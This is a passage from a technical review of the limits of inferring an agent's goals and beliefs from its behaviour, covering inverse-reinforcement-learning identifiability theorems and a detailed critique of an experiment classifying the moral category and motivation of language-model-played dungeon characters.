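| Which outcome of a risky action the agent likes (redistribution) | None | Can reverse them when the odds change |
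| Rewards in places the agent never visits | None while it stays away | Can reverse them if it starts from there |

The ambiguity can be worse than in the signpost example. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a new environment changes the probabilities of where an action leads, then for any value one picks, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires that rewards can depend on where an action happens to lead, as they do in the signpost example. A learning program could therefore infer a reward that accounts for everything an agent did in a simulator, with no guarantee that this reward predicts what the agent will do outside it.

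An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. A perfect agent that prefers A to B takes A every time, whether the difference in value is tiny or enormous. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent follows the exp(β × payoff) rule from the mouse example, so its mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If β is 1 and it takes A 73% of the time, A is worth 1 more than B. If it takes A 95% of the time, the difference is about 3. Skalse and colleagues show that the full policy of such an agent leaves only shaping and redistribution unsettled. But the observer has to know β to infer how strongly the agent prefers A, since an agent with half the β and twice the rewards would make exactly the same choices.

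### How beliefs and desires trade off

In these models the agent knows the odds as well as the observer does. If the agent might be mistaken about them, the observer has to infer from each choice both what the agent wants and what it believes the odds are.

Suppose gold is buried on either the left or the right, and an agent that can dig only once digs on the left. A confident agent might think the gold is on the left with probability 0.8, and value it at 5 wherever it is. A choosy agent might think both sides are equally likely, but value the gold at 8 on the left and 2 on the right, perhaps because the path home from the left is easier.

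| Agent | Probability of left | Value on the left | Value on the right | Expected value of digging left | Expected value of digging right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| Choosy | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

The choice depends only on probability multiplied by value, so any probability p between 0 and 1 that the gold is on the left can explain it. If the agent values gold on the left at 4/p and gold on the right at 1/(1 − p), the products are always 4 and 1. For example, an agent that thinks there is only a 10% chance the gold is on the left will dig there if it values gold there at 40 and gold on the right at about 1.1.

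Finer measurements would not distinguish the two agents. Both would pay up to 4 to dig on the left and up to 1 to dig on the right, and if both were Boltzmann-rational with the same β, they would dig on the wrong side equally often. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the true odds gets a definite answer, but it may be wrong. If the odds really are even, this observer will conclude that the confident agent values gold more when it is on the left.

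To tell the two agents apart, the observer has to change one of the unknowns and keep the other fixed. Suppose someone both agents trust tells them the chance of left is 30%. For the confident agent, digging left is now worth 1.5 and digging right 3.5, so it switches to the right. For the choosy agent, digging left is worth 2.4 and digging right 1.4, so it stays on the left. Viewers of the food-truck scenes had a similar advantage because they could tell which trucks the student had seen.

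In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find that an optimal policy reveals n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions, if the observer knows the reward but starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities. For ten states and four actions that is 20 bits, while the environment has 360 independent transition probabilities, each of which could take any value from 0 to 1.

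There are mⁿ possible policies of this kind, so n log₂ m bits is also the most that a single policy could reveal about anything. If the observer doesn't know the reward either, the same 20 bits have to cover both what the agent wants and what the world is like. A choice between left and right reveals at most one bit, which is too little to single out one combination of beliefs and values from an endless range. Watching the agent in more environments adds more bits, but only a limited number from each.

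### When the agent may be irrational

All these agents are at least reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and foolishness. The observer knows the whole policy, so it can predict every action, and has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) equals that policy.

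There is always such a pair, whatever R is, because nothing stops a planner from turning R into exactly the behaviour in question. A traveller who always helps merchants could be any of these:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Merchants to travel safely | Sensibly |
| Merchants to be stranded | By picking whatever defeats his aim most thoroughly |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine, whatever he wants |
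| To perform each action that he in fact performs | By taking the best immediate payoff |
| To avoid each action that he in fact performs | By taking the worst immediate payoff |

Most of these pairs are absurd. Scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Running the planner on the reward generates the traveller's behaviour, so a pair that accounts for the behaviour can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last three pairs in the table come close to that minimum, because one can build each from a list of the traveller's actions and a few more instructions, such as "want whatever is on the list".

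Adding a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner turns the sensible explanation into the stranded-merchants one. The two are therefore about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's aims from their exact opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one comparison the paper cites, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex remains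 a conjecture supported by examples. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the rest of their case for programming languages in which steps such as adding a minus sign are short.

An assistant that watches someone to work out what she wants, and then acts for her, could serve her very badly. Its regret is the amount by which its results fall short of the best possible, by her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible.

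### What assumptions and varied environments restore

People nevertheless judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and write that their result is "no reason for despair", since a few of these assumptions might be enough to infer the rest, given sufficient data.

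Modest assumptions remove the worst cases. If the traveller does better than chance at getting what he wants, he doesn't want merchants stranded, and he isn't following a routine that ignores his wishes. If his goals concern outcomes in the world and not his own movements, he doesn't want to perform the actions on the list for their own sake. MacDermott and colleagues needed the same restriction to stop every predictable agent from counting as perfectly goal-directed.

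The remaining disagreements are the sort that people have about each other. Suppose a man announces every morning that he is going to the monastery, but spends every day at the tavern. He may prefer the tavern and be embarrassed about it, or he may want to pray and lack self-control. Neither account makes him perverse, but locking the tavern door would help him only if the second is true. An observer could settle the matter by assuming that people want whatever they choose, as economists do when they infer preferences from purchases, but this rules out weakness of will in advance. A false assumption of this kind can also be worse than admitting ignorance, because it leads to confident mistakes.

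Amin and Singh instead propose watching the same agent in several environments. Each environment adds inequalities, and only the reward functions that satisfy all of them remain possible. On the road with the broken signpost, watching for one day after the repair is enough to tell someone who prefers the village from someone who prefers the monastery. Amin and Singh show that if the states and actions are fixed but the observer can choose how likely each action is to lead to each state, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward function up to its units. If the observer must choose from a limited list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step does nearly as well as the best possible selection.

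This strong result relies on the strong assumption that the agent acts optimally in every environment, including ones it has never met. Even then, no number of environments can rule out the possibility that the agent wants nothing, so Amin and Singh don't require their method to identify such an agent.

Observing an agent in varied environments also cannot rule out that it plans perversely. An agent that sensibly pursues a reward R will behave the same in every possible environment as one that has the reward −R and acts against it. Varied environments can therefore show what an agent wants only if the observer already has some idea, from a source other than its behaviour, of how it chooses. When the agent is a person, the observer might get that idea from being a person too, but there is less reason to trust it when the agent is of an unfamiliar kind.

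### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Suppose the observer makes every helpful assumption and wants only to predict what the agent will do in an unfamiliar situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much the observer can rule out.

They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world, meaning a set of rules for how each thing affects the others. The agent chooses whatever its model predicts will give the highest expected utility. It is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer has seen the results of every available decision there and can measure the utility the agent is trying to maximise. The only unknown is the rest of the agent's causal model.

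In the worked example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1, also affects recovery. Patients fall into five equally common types, and neither the observer nor the AI can see which type a patient is.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
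| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so the AI prescribes B. Now a hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for patients of types 1 and 4. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to treatment at level 1, and the AI's model could contain any prediction about their responses.

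Bellot and colleagues give two models that both fit all the evidence. In one, B would cure 80% of the new patients and A 20%, so an AI with that model would keep prescribing B. In the other, A would cure 80% and B 40%, so the AI would switch to A. We can't tell which model the AI has by watching it with its original patients, however long we watch.

The evidence does narrow the range of possibilities, though. In the worst case for B, it cures only types 1 and 4 while A cures everyone except type 1, which puts B 40 percentage points behind. In the best case for B, it cures everyone while A cures only type 4, which puts B 80 points ahead. So B's advantage in the AI's model lies between −0.4 and +0.8, whereas without any evidence it could lie anywhere from −1 to +1. The range still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment as the better one.

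Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision in this kind of case exactly when some alternative has a worst-case advantage above zero. That advantage depends heavily on how common the new condition was before. If a share q of the original patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates as types 1 and 4, B's worst-case advantage would be 1.5q − 1, which gives the −0.4 above when q = 0.4. If more than two thirds of the patients had been at level 1, the advantage would be positive, and the observer could be certain that the AI would prescribe B.

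The bounds get wider as the assumptions weaken:

| What the observer assumes about the AI | Lowest possible advantage of B over A | Lowest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs about the original patients are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs are right to within 0.1 (in total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which is at least 90% likely to count a measured recovery as one | −0.64 | −0.82 |
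| It pursues its own idea of health, with no known relation to measured recovery | −1 | −1 |

The observer has learned nothing in the last row, since −1 is the lowest possible value. As with the buried gold, an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can learn little about its model of the world from its behaviour. The same happens if the AI knows that something about the patients will change but the observer has no information about how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the past evidence. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range, as does knowing something about what causes what.

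Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even in the original environment. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person affected would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is compatible with an agent believing its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer could never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent believes they are unfair.

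These are worst-case limits because they allow for every causal model that agrees with the evidence, including models that no training process is likely to produce. A doctor who has seen how similar drugs work might predict the AI correctly nine times out of ten, but she would be relying on her own knowledge of medicine and of such systems. The theory does not guarantee that she is right.

### Separating two sources of uncertainty

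The results so far show that ambiguity exists, but not how much of it there is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide a way to measure it in bits. They define "goal revelation" as the mutual information between a person's goal G and the trajectory ξ, which is the sequence of states that an observer sees. The uncertainty that remains after watching has two parts:

H(G | ξ) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | ξ)

Z is the behaviour class, which groups all goals that lead to the same policy. H(G | Z) measures what the paper calls aliasing, where different goals produce the same behaviour. H(Z | ξ) measures ambiguity in a narrower sense, where different behaviours produce the same visible outcome.

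Suppose a simulated agent is equally likely to want wealth, safety, exploration or speed, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. In a certain building, agents that want wealth or safety walk straight to the vault and stay there. Explorers wander through every room and then leave, and agents that want speed leave at once. The observer sees only where each agent ends up. If an agent is in the vault, wealth and safety remain equally likely because they lead to the same behaviour. This aliasing leaves 1 bit unresolved in half of all cases, or 0.5 bits on average. If an agent is outside, exploration and speed remain equally likely, which adds an average of 0.5 bits of ambiguity, so the observer has learned 1 of the 2 bits.

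A camera in the corridor would recover the half bit lost to ambiguity, because explorers and fast agents take different routes. No camera would recover the half bit lost to aliasing, so the observer would have to change the building, for instance by setting fire to the vault. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can never learn more than one of the 6.6 bits there are to learn about the goal.

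They calculated both parts for their simulations with five possible goals. The simulated person picks whichever of eight actions is most likely to achieve the goal, and the observer sees the outcome but not the action. The outcomes removed 0.50 of the initial 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Aliasing accounted for only 0.14 of the remaining bits, and ambiguity for the other 1.69. Two or more goals shared a best action in about a third of the situations.

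Most of what this observer missed was therefore due to a poor view. Someone who could also see the action would learn about 94% of the total, missing only the 0.14 bits lost to aliasing. That assumes the observer knows which action a person with each goal would choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour can't supply this knowledge.

### How large the ambiguity is in practice

The 94% figure is not an estimate for real agents. In the simulation, each goal was one of five possible outcomes, and each action led to those outcomes with randomly chosen probabilities, so two goals shared a best action only by coincidence. Real goals overlap more systematically, because money and safety are useful for almost any goal, and a would-be robber has good reason to act like a kind traveller. But real agents also act many times in many situations, and one situation where two motives lead to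 different actions may be enough to tell the motives apart.

The theorems don't show which of these effects is larger. Ng and Russell's condition and the catalogue by Skalse and colleagues show which reward functions are compatible with a policy, but not how many of those are likely to occur in any actual agent. Skalse and colleagues also assume unlimited data, and they describe as an open problem how much information a data set of realistic size contains. A real observer has a short record and an approximate idea of how the agent chooses. The short record makes inference harder than in the theorems, but a good list of likely motives, if the observer has one, can make it much easier. To find out how much can be inferred under those conditions, researchers have to test their inferences on agents whose motives they already know and count the mistakes.

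## A controlled experiment with 36 assigned profiles

Starace and Soule ran a test of this kind with simulated characters in a text game. They told a language model what sort of character to play, recorded what it did, and trained classifiers to infer the instructions from the record. The classifiers identified a character's motivation almost every time, but its moral category only about a third of the time. The final version of their paper, *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

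### The game

Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, plays all the characters. For each one, it is given a moral category and a motivation and told to stay true to both while it looks for the way out of a dungeon with a 10-by-10 grid of rooms.

About 81% of the rooms contain an encounter, which is a moral dilemma with three possible responses: engage, disrupt or ignore. The designers wrote each encounter so that engaging suits one moral category and disrupting goes against it. Ignoring only postpones the decision, because the encounter stays in the room. Another 15% contain loot, which the agent can take or leave, to test its motivation.

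Every choice earns points, and the number depends on the character's profile. The points for two pieces of loot show how this works:

| Item | Choice | Wealth | Safety | Exploration | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Idol | Take | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Golden Idol | Leave | 0 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Wheel of Time | Take | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Wheel of Time | Leave | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 |

The idol is valuable but heavy, so a character in a hurry should leave it. The wheel takes five turns off the turn counter, which gives an explorer longer to wander. The paper describes the wheel as also attractive to characters that want speed, although they would score more points by leaving it.

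Before each action, the agent has to ask one question about the room or the available choices. It may not mention its moral category or motivation in the question, or ask what it should do. Nobody answers the question, but the classifiers can use it as extra evidence. A year earlier, Starace and Soule (2025) had concluded in *A Systematic Evaluation of Multi-modal Approaches to Complex Player Profile Classification* that a list of chosen actions can't show why a player helped a merchant, and that a game would have to talk with its players to find out.

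A game ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 200 turns, and lasts about 76 decisions on average. A program then calculates a score for staying in role by dividing the points the agent earned by the most it could have earned with its profile. A game counts only if this score is at least 0.7. After removing games from the development period and games with too few decisions, Starace and Soule had 10,338 left. They trained the classifiers on 70% of these, used about 15% to choose between versions of them, and kept 1,559 for the final test. They put each game whole into one of the three groups, because otherwise a classifier could have done well on the test by recognising games it had partly seen before.

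One classifier, a Longformer, infers the moral category. It is a transformer network adapted to long sequences. The other, a BiLSTM, infers the motivation. It is an older kind of network that processes a sequence step by step in both directions. For each turn, the classifiers receive descriptions of the room, encounter and loot, along with the action, the agent's question and the change that followed. A language program converts each of these six texts into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. Another 45 numbers cover details such as timing and the agent's position.

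The classifiers' input therefore includes what the agent was responding to and how it worded its questions, as well as its moves.

### Accuracy and information

| | Motivation | Moral category |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 9 |
| Chance level | 25% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy | 98–100% | 34.0% |
| Uncertainty beforehand | 2.00 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Information recovered | 1.95 bits | 0.52 bits |
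| Share of information recovered | About 97% | About 16% |

The motivation classifier identified every character that wanted safety or speed, and 99.5% of those that wanted wealth or exploration. The 34.0% for moral category is the average of three training runs from different random starting points, which scored 33.1%, 34.6% and 34.3%. An earlier version of the paper reported 48.9%. With 1,559 test games, the error bar is about 2.4 percentage points, so the moral category classifier does better than chance.

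Together, the two classifiers identified the whole profile correctly in 34.0% of games, the same rate as for moral category alone, because they hardly ever got the motivation wrong. A typical mistake was to recognise that a Lawful Good character wanted wealth but assign it to another moral category.

The wrong answers were informative too. By Fano's inequality, a classifier that picks the right one of nine equally common categories 34% of the time must provide at least 0.27 bits of information about the right category. This classifier provided nearly twice that, and sampling error explains only about 0.03 bits of the total. Its mistakes therefore can't have been spread evenly over the other categories.

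Starace and Soule accept that their experiments can't show whether the missing 84% is absent from the behaviour or the classifiers failed to find it. They also compare their result with Ng and Russell's finding about rewards, but the comparison is loose because Ng and Russell's observer knows an agent's entire policy. This classifier had about 800 training games for each moral category, which is few for a large neural network.

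The classifier's history also suggests that 34% is not a hard limit. The older LSTM networks levelled off at about 24%. The first Longformer in the final comparison averaged 28.4% on the test games, and a slower learning rate and a narrower network raised that to 34.0%, with no change to the characters or their games. Making a network bigger did not reliably help, and neither did a "curriculum" that taught it to separate opposites such as Lawful Good and Chaotic Evil before the harder pairs. A better training method or more games might raise the figure further.

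### Which moral categories are recognisable

Recall varied widely. The classifier identified 59.4% of Chaotic Evil characters but only 23.2% of Lawful Neutral ones. Recall averaged 43.0% for the three evil categories and 30.5% for the three good ones.

Most of this difference comes from Chaotic Evil. The three evil categories average 43.0%, but Chaotic Evil is at 59.4%, so Lawful Evil and Neutral Evil average only about 35%, some 4 points above the good categories. With roughly 170 test games in each category, the error bar on that 4-point gap is about 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The result clearly shows that Chaotic Evil is easy to recognise, but it is only weak evidence that evil in general is.

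When the classifier misjudged good or neutral characters, it tended to call them True Neutral. A classifier that defaults to one answer in doubtful cases will be wrong more often when it gives that answer, so a True Neutral label may mean little more than that no other label clearly fit. In an earlier version of the study, the classifier almost never called anyone True Neutral, so this tendency may depend as much on how the classifier learned as on how the characters behaved.

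Starace and Soule explain the pattern by arguing that harmful acts are more distinctive than helpful ones. They draw on the distinction in moral philosophy between negative duties, such as not betraying anyone, and positive duties, such as promoting other people's welfare. Breaking a negative duty means doing the particular thing it forbids, but you can fulfil a positive duty in many ways, including by leaving someone alone. An observer can therefore be fairly sure when they have seen a betrayal, but may be unable to tell good conduct from ordinary politeness or obedience.

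Only part of this argument applies to the game. Several kinds of character have a reason to choose the helpful response. If many kinds would free a captive but only one would sell him, an observer learns much more about an agent from seeing it sell him than from seeing it free him. But the agents can't invent new ways of being kind, because every encounter offers the same three responses.

They also cite the Knobe effect, the finding that people are more likely to see a side effect as intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. They suggest that their classifiers may exploit a similar asymmetry. But the Knobe effect is about human judgement, and a classifier learns whichever patterns go with the labels. It should give cruelty more weight than kindness only if cruelty is more useful for telling the labels apart.

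### Whether the classifier recognises a reluctant actor

The high recall on Chaotic Evil might instead be a result of safety training. Llama 3.1-8B was trained to avoid causing harm, so when its instructions call for cruelty, it might show hesitation, odd wording or exaggerated villainy. A classifier that learned to spot these signs would be recognising a model acting against its training, and might do no better than usual with an agent that was cruel by nature.

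Starace and Soule give three reasons for doubting this. One is that the classifier identifies motivation as well in evil characters as in others, which they argue wouldn't happen if safety training had distorted the model's behaviour. But motivation shows mainly in what an agent does with loot, and safety training could make a model less likely to torture a prisoner without making it less likely to pick up a golden idol.

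They also argue that a general distortion would affect all the evil categories alike, whereas recall differs among them. This argument assumes that safety training interferes equally with every evil role. It might easily interfere more with a violent Chaotic Evil character than with a Lawful Evil one that follows the rules, and the rival explanation would then predict the same differences in recall.

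Their remaining argument is that the 0.7 filter should have removed games where the model resisted its role. The filter scores only the options an agent picks, so it can't detect reluctance in the wording of a question. Even its scores for actions can be surprising. In one of the paper's examples, a Chaotic Evil agent reports abuse and still gets 0.9 for staying in role.

Other research suggests that language models are poor at playing villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model then scored each performance, deducting points for anything out of character.

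| Moral level of the character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The models often replaced cunning with open aggression. In one scene, where a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match instead of a battle of wits. If Llama plays evil characters the same way, its villains may be easy to recognise because they are crude. This would fit the high recall for Chaotic Evil, the category closest to plain aggression, and the much lower recall for the two evil categories that call for more restraint.

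Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the poor performances, but they did not compare the same model with and without it. Some of their figures also suggest another cause. Loyal moral paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, slightly more than the 3.33 for cruel villains, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would make loyalty difficult to portray. Their ranking of models also omits Llama 3.1-8B. Their study therefore makes the rival explanation more plausible without showing that it accounts for the recall on Chaotic Evil.

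Both explanations could be partly right. Starace and Soule acknowledge that running the game with a model that has little or no safety training would help to separate them. If Chaotic Evil remained much easier to recognise than the other categories, their explanation would gain support. Traces of safety training would be the more likely cause if the advantage disappeared.

### How the design affects the scores

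The 0.7 filter selects agents that earned most of the available points, yet the classifier still failed to identify two thirds of their moral categories. This can happen because the designers sometimes gave neighbouring moral categories identical points for the same encounter. If freeing a captive is the best choice for Lawful Good, Neutral Good and Lawful Neutral characters, an agent that frees every captive it meets gets a perfect score in any of those three roles. Passing the filter shows that an agent is playing its assigned role acceptably, but not that its behaviour would be wrong for a different role.

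Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this aliasing, and its extent depends partly on the designers' choices. One could measure it by simulating ideal characters that always take the option with the most points and checking how many moral categories their behaviour leaves indistinguishable. If these characters were easy to tell apart, the low accuracy would have to come from how Llama played its characters or from the classifier. If even the ideal characters often behaved alike, much of the 34% would reflect how the designers wrote the encounters.

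The agents' instructions also make motivation easier to infer. A character that wants wealth is told, "If it has value, you must have it." One that wants safety is told that protective items are "of the utmost importance", and one that wants speed should look for items that save turns. The dungeon contains these kinds of loot. For the moral category, the instructions give the name and refer to the second edition of the Dungeons & Dragons *Player's Handbook*, so the model has to recall the rules and work out how they apply to each dilemma.

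The instructions for a motivation in effect list what the agent should collect, while those for a moral category describe a general outlook. A motivation with no matching loot, such as revenge, might be much harder to recognise, and a moral category might be easy to recognise if its instructions said "free every captive". The experiment shows that a classifier can recover instructions about specific, visible choices more easily than broad instructions that the agent has to interpret. It doesn't show that motivations are always easier to infer than values.

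An earlier stage of the project supports this caution. In a smaller dungeon of 25 rooms, where games averaged about eight decisions, a simple classifier that used only summary statistics of each game scored 51.2% on motivation and 24.4% on moral category, both about twice the chance level. Classifiers identified motivation almost perfectly only when Starace and Soule used longer games and classifiers that took into account the order and content of events.

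Starace and Soule tested whether the classifier did badly on moral category because the agents faced too few dilemmas. When they raised the share of rooms with encounters from 30% to 81%, an LSTM's accuracy on moral category rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%. Its accuracy on motivation went from 99.7% to 99.9%, even though the share of rooms with loot fell from 60% to 15%. More dilemmas of the same kind therefore don't help much, though different ones might.

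The LSTM recognised motivation in 99.7 to 99.9% of games without any of the agents' questions, so the actions and their surroundings were enough. If the classifier had depended on the questions, its near-perfect accuracy would be weak evidence of what actions reveal, because a question can give the motivation away. For example, one agent asked, "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?", which almost states its greed outright.

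Adding the questions left the LSTM's accuracy on moral category unchanged at 23.0%, even though some questions are plainly about helping captives and others about exploiting them. A question about how to free a captive doesn't show whether the agent cares about the captive or about the law, and questions about exploitation may only identify evil characters who were already identifiable from their actions.

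The comparison covers only the LSTM. The Longformer behind the final 34.0% also received the questions, and it may have used them in ways the LSTM could not. The LSTM results show that a classifier can recognise motivation without the agents' questions, but not how much of the 34.0% comes from actions alone.

### Characters played by other models

All the games so far came from one language model. To test whether the classifiers generalise to other models, Starace and Soule had three more models play the same 36 profiles, then ran the original classifiers on those games without retraining them. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are about the same size as the first. The third, Llama 3.3-70B, is much larger and belongs to the first model's family.

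| | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New games before filtering | – | 1,080 | 1,080 | 540 |
| Accuracy on moral category | 34.0% | 16.4% | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| Accuracy on motivation | 100% | 59% | 60% | 64% |
| Recall for safety | 100% | 21% | 6% | 6% |
| Recall for speed | 100% | 64% | 91% | 44% |
| Recall for exploration | 99% | 50% | 43% | 94% |
| Recall for wealth | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
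| Average words in a question | 14.2 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 40.5 |

When the model changed, accuracy at recognising motivation fell from near-perfect to about 60%, still well above the 25% expected by chance. But the results varied widely. When Mistral or the larger Llama played characters that wanted safety, the classifier identified only 6% of them, about a quarter of what random guessing would have found.

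We would need the classifier's precision for wealth, as well as its high recall, to judge whether it recognises wealth-seekers in the new games. A classifier can find every wealth-seeker by defaulting to "wealth" in uncertain cases, and the many safety-seekers it missed must have received some other label, possibly "wealth".

The paper describes accuracy on moral category as falling to chance for all three new models, which is too pessimistic for Qwen and Mistral. Over 1,080 games, blind guessing would seldom score more than 2 points above or below 11.1%, so their scores of 16.4% and 21.5% show that some predictive ability carried over. The scores cover only games that passed the 0.7 filter, so the actual numbers of games are smaller, but both scores would still be distinguishable from chance if only a quarter had passed.

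The results don't rule out that the filter left more games in some categories than in others, which would help a classifier that happened to favour the common ones. Still, the straightforward interpretation is that the moral-category classifier learned some general signs of character and some patterns specific to Llama 3.1-8B.

The moral-category classifier performed at chance on Llama 3.3-70B's games. It labelled 99% of the characters Lawful Good, so it was right only about as often as that label happened to be correct. To check for a software fault, Starace and Soule ran the original model's games through the same procedure. On those games, the moral-category classifier used all nine labels, none of them more than 19% of the time, and the motivation classifier again scored 100%. The problem therefore lay in how the moral-category classifier responded to the larger model's games.

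Their explanation is that each model asks questions in its own style. The larger Llama's questions are nearly three times as long as the original model's. When they had another language model guess which of the four models wrote each question, it was right on 73% of 60 questions, compared with 25% by chance. In a separate program's comparison of meaning, Mistral's questions were the most similar to the original model's, and the larger Llama's were among the least similar. Accuracy on moral category follows the same order as question length, from Mistral to Qwen to the larger Llama.

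Poorly chosen actions do not seem to be the cause. The language model that judged the questions also rated how well each action suited the agent's question and moral category, and Llama 3.3-70B scored among the best on both. These ratings are a rough guide because they cover only 12 examples from each model.

The evidence that style matters is good, but four models are too few to show that it explains most of the loss. The models may also have made different choices in the dungeon. Training the classifiers without the questions and repeating the test on the new models would check this directly. Removing the questions should reduce accuracy on the original games only slightly, if the Longformer resembles the LSTM in this respect. If the retrained classifiers did much better on Qwen and the larger Llama, the wording of the questions would have been the main obstacle. If they did no better,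 the models probably express the same profile through different actions.

The transfer test also can't show how much the other models' behaviour reveals about their profiles, because the classifiers weren't trained on it. A classifier trained on Llama 3.3-70B's own games might reach 34% or do considerably better. If it did considerably better, the transfer failure would resemble observer C's, and a few labelled games from the new model might be enough to correct it.

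## How the same result can be reported as weak or strong

The classifiers in the dungeon experiment identified the right moral category in 34.0% of games, and the right whole profile equally often. Random guessing would get the category right one time in nine and the profile one time in 36, so the same accuracy is 3.1 times chance for the category and 12.2 times chance for the profile. Starace and Soule's abstract gives the larger ratio. Both ratios are correct, but the larger one makes the classifiers seem much better at inferring an agent's values.

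| Measure | Motivation | Moral category | Whole profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 98–100% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Times-chance ratio | 3.9–4.0 | 3.1 | 12.2 |
| Highest possible ratio | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0.97–1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Information recovered | 1.95 bits | 0.52 bits | At least 2.47 bits |
| Uncertainty beforehand | 2.00 bits | 3.17 bits | 5.17 bits |
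| Share of information recovered | About 97% | About 16% | At least 48% |

### How an easy label raises a combined score

The ratio of 12.2 is 3.1 multiplied by four, and the factor of four comes entirely from recognising the motivation. An observer who always recognised the motivation but picked the moral category at random would get 11.1% of profiles right, which is four times chance, without having learned anything about the characters' values.

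Adding any easily read label has the same effect. Suppose each character also wore a coat in one of ten equally common colours, and the game log recorded the colour. There would be 360 kinds of character, and the classifiers would still identify 34.0% of them. But the ratio would rise to 122, and the share of information recovered would rise from 48% to 68%. Chance-corrected accuracy would rise only from 0.32 to 0.34, so it is the safest of the three measures for a combined label.

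The 2.47 bits for the whole profile is the sum of 1.95 and 0.52. The two amounts don't overlap, because every motivation occurs about equally often with every moral category. The sum is a minimum because the two answers together may carry extra information, for instance if the mistakes about moral category follow one pattern for wealth-seekers and another for explorers. A calculation from the full confusion matrix would include that information, but there were only 1,559 test games to fill its 1,296 cells.

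The profile accuracy alone guarantees a much lower figure. By Fano's inequality, 34.0% accuracy over 36 equally common profiles guarantees only 0.86 bits, because it doesn't show that the wrong answers nearly always have the right motivation.

### The gap between motivation and moral category

Starace and Soule describe a 6.1-fold gap between the two labels, which they get by dividing one share of information by the other. The shares they print, 97% and 16.3%, give 6.0, and rounding doesn't quite explain the difference. Their confusion matrix for motivation may do so. It works out at 1.97 bits, or 98.7% of the total, and dividing that by 16.3% gives 6.1. The discrepancy is trivial compared with the effect of choosing another unit:

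| Unit | Motivation | Moral category | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times-chance ratio | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.3-fold |
| Accuracy | 99.75% | 34.0% | 2.9-fold |
| Bits recovered | 1.95 | 0.52 | 3.75-fold |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 1.00 | 0.26 | 3.9-fold |
| Share of information recovered | 97% | 16.3% | 6.0-fold |
| Bits still unknown | 0.05 | 2.65 | About 50-fold |

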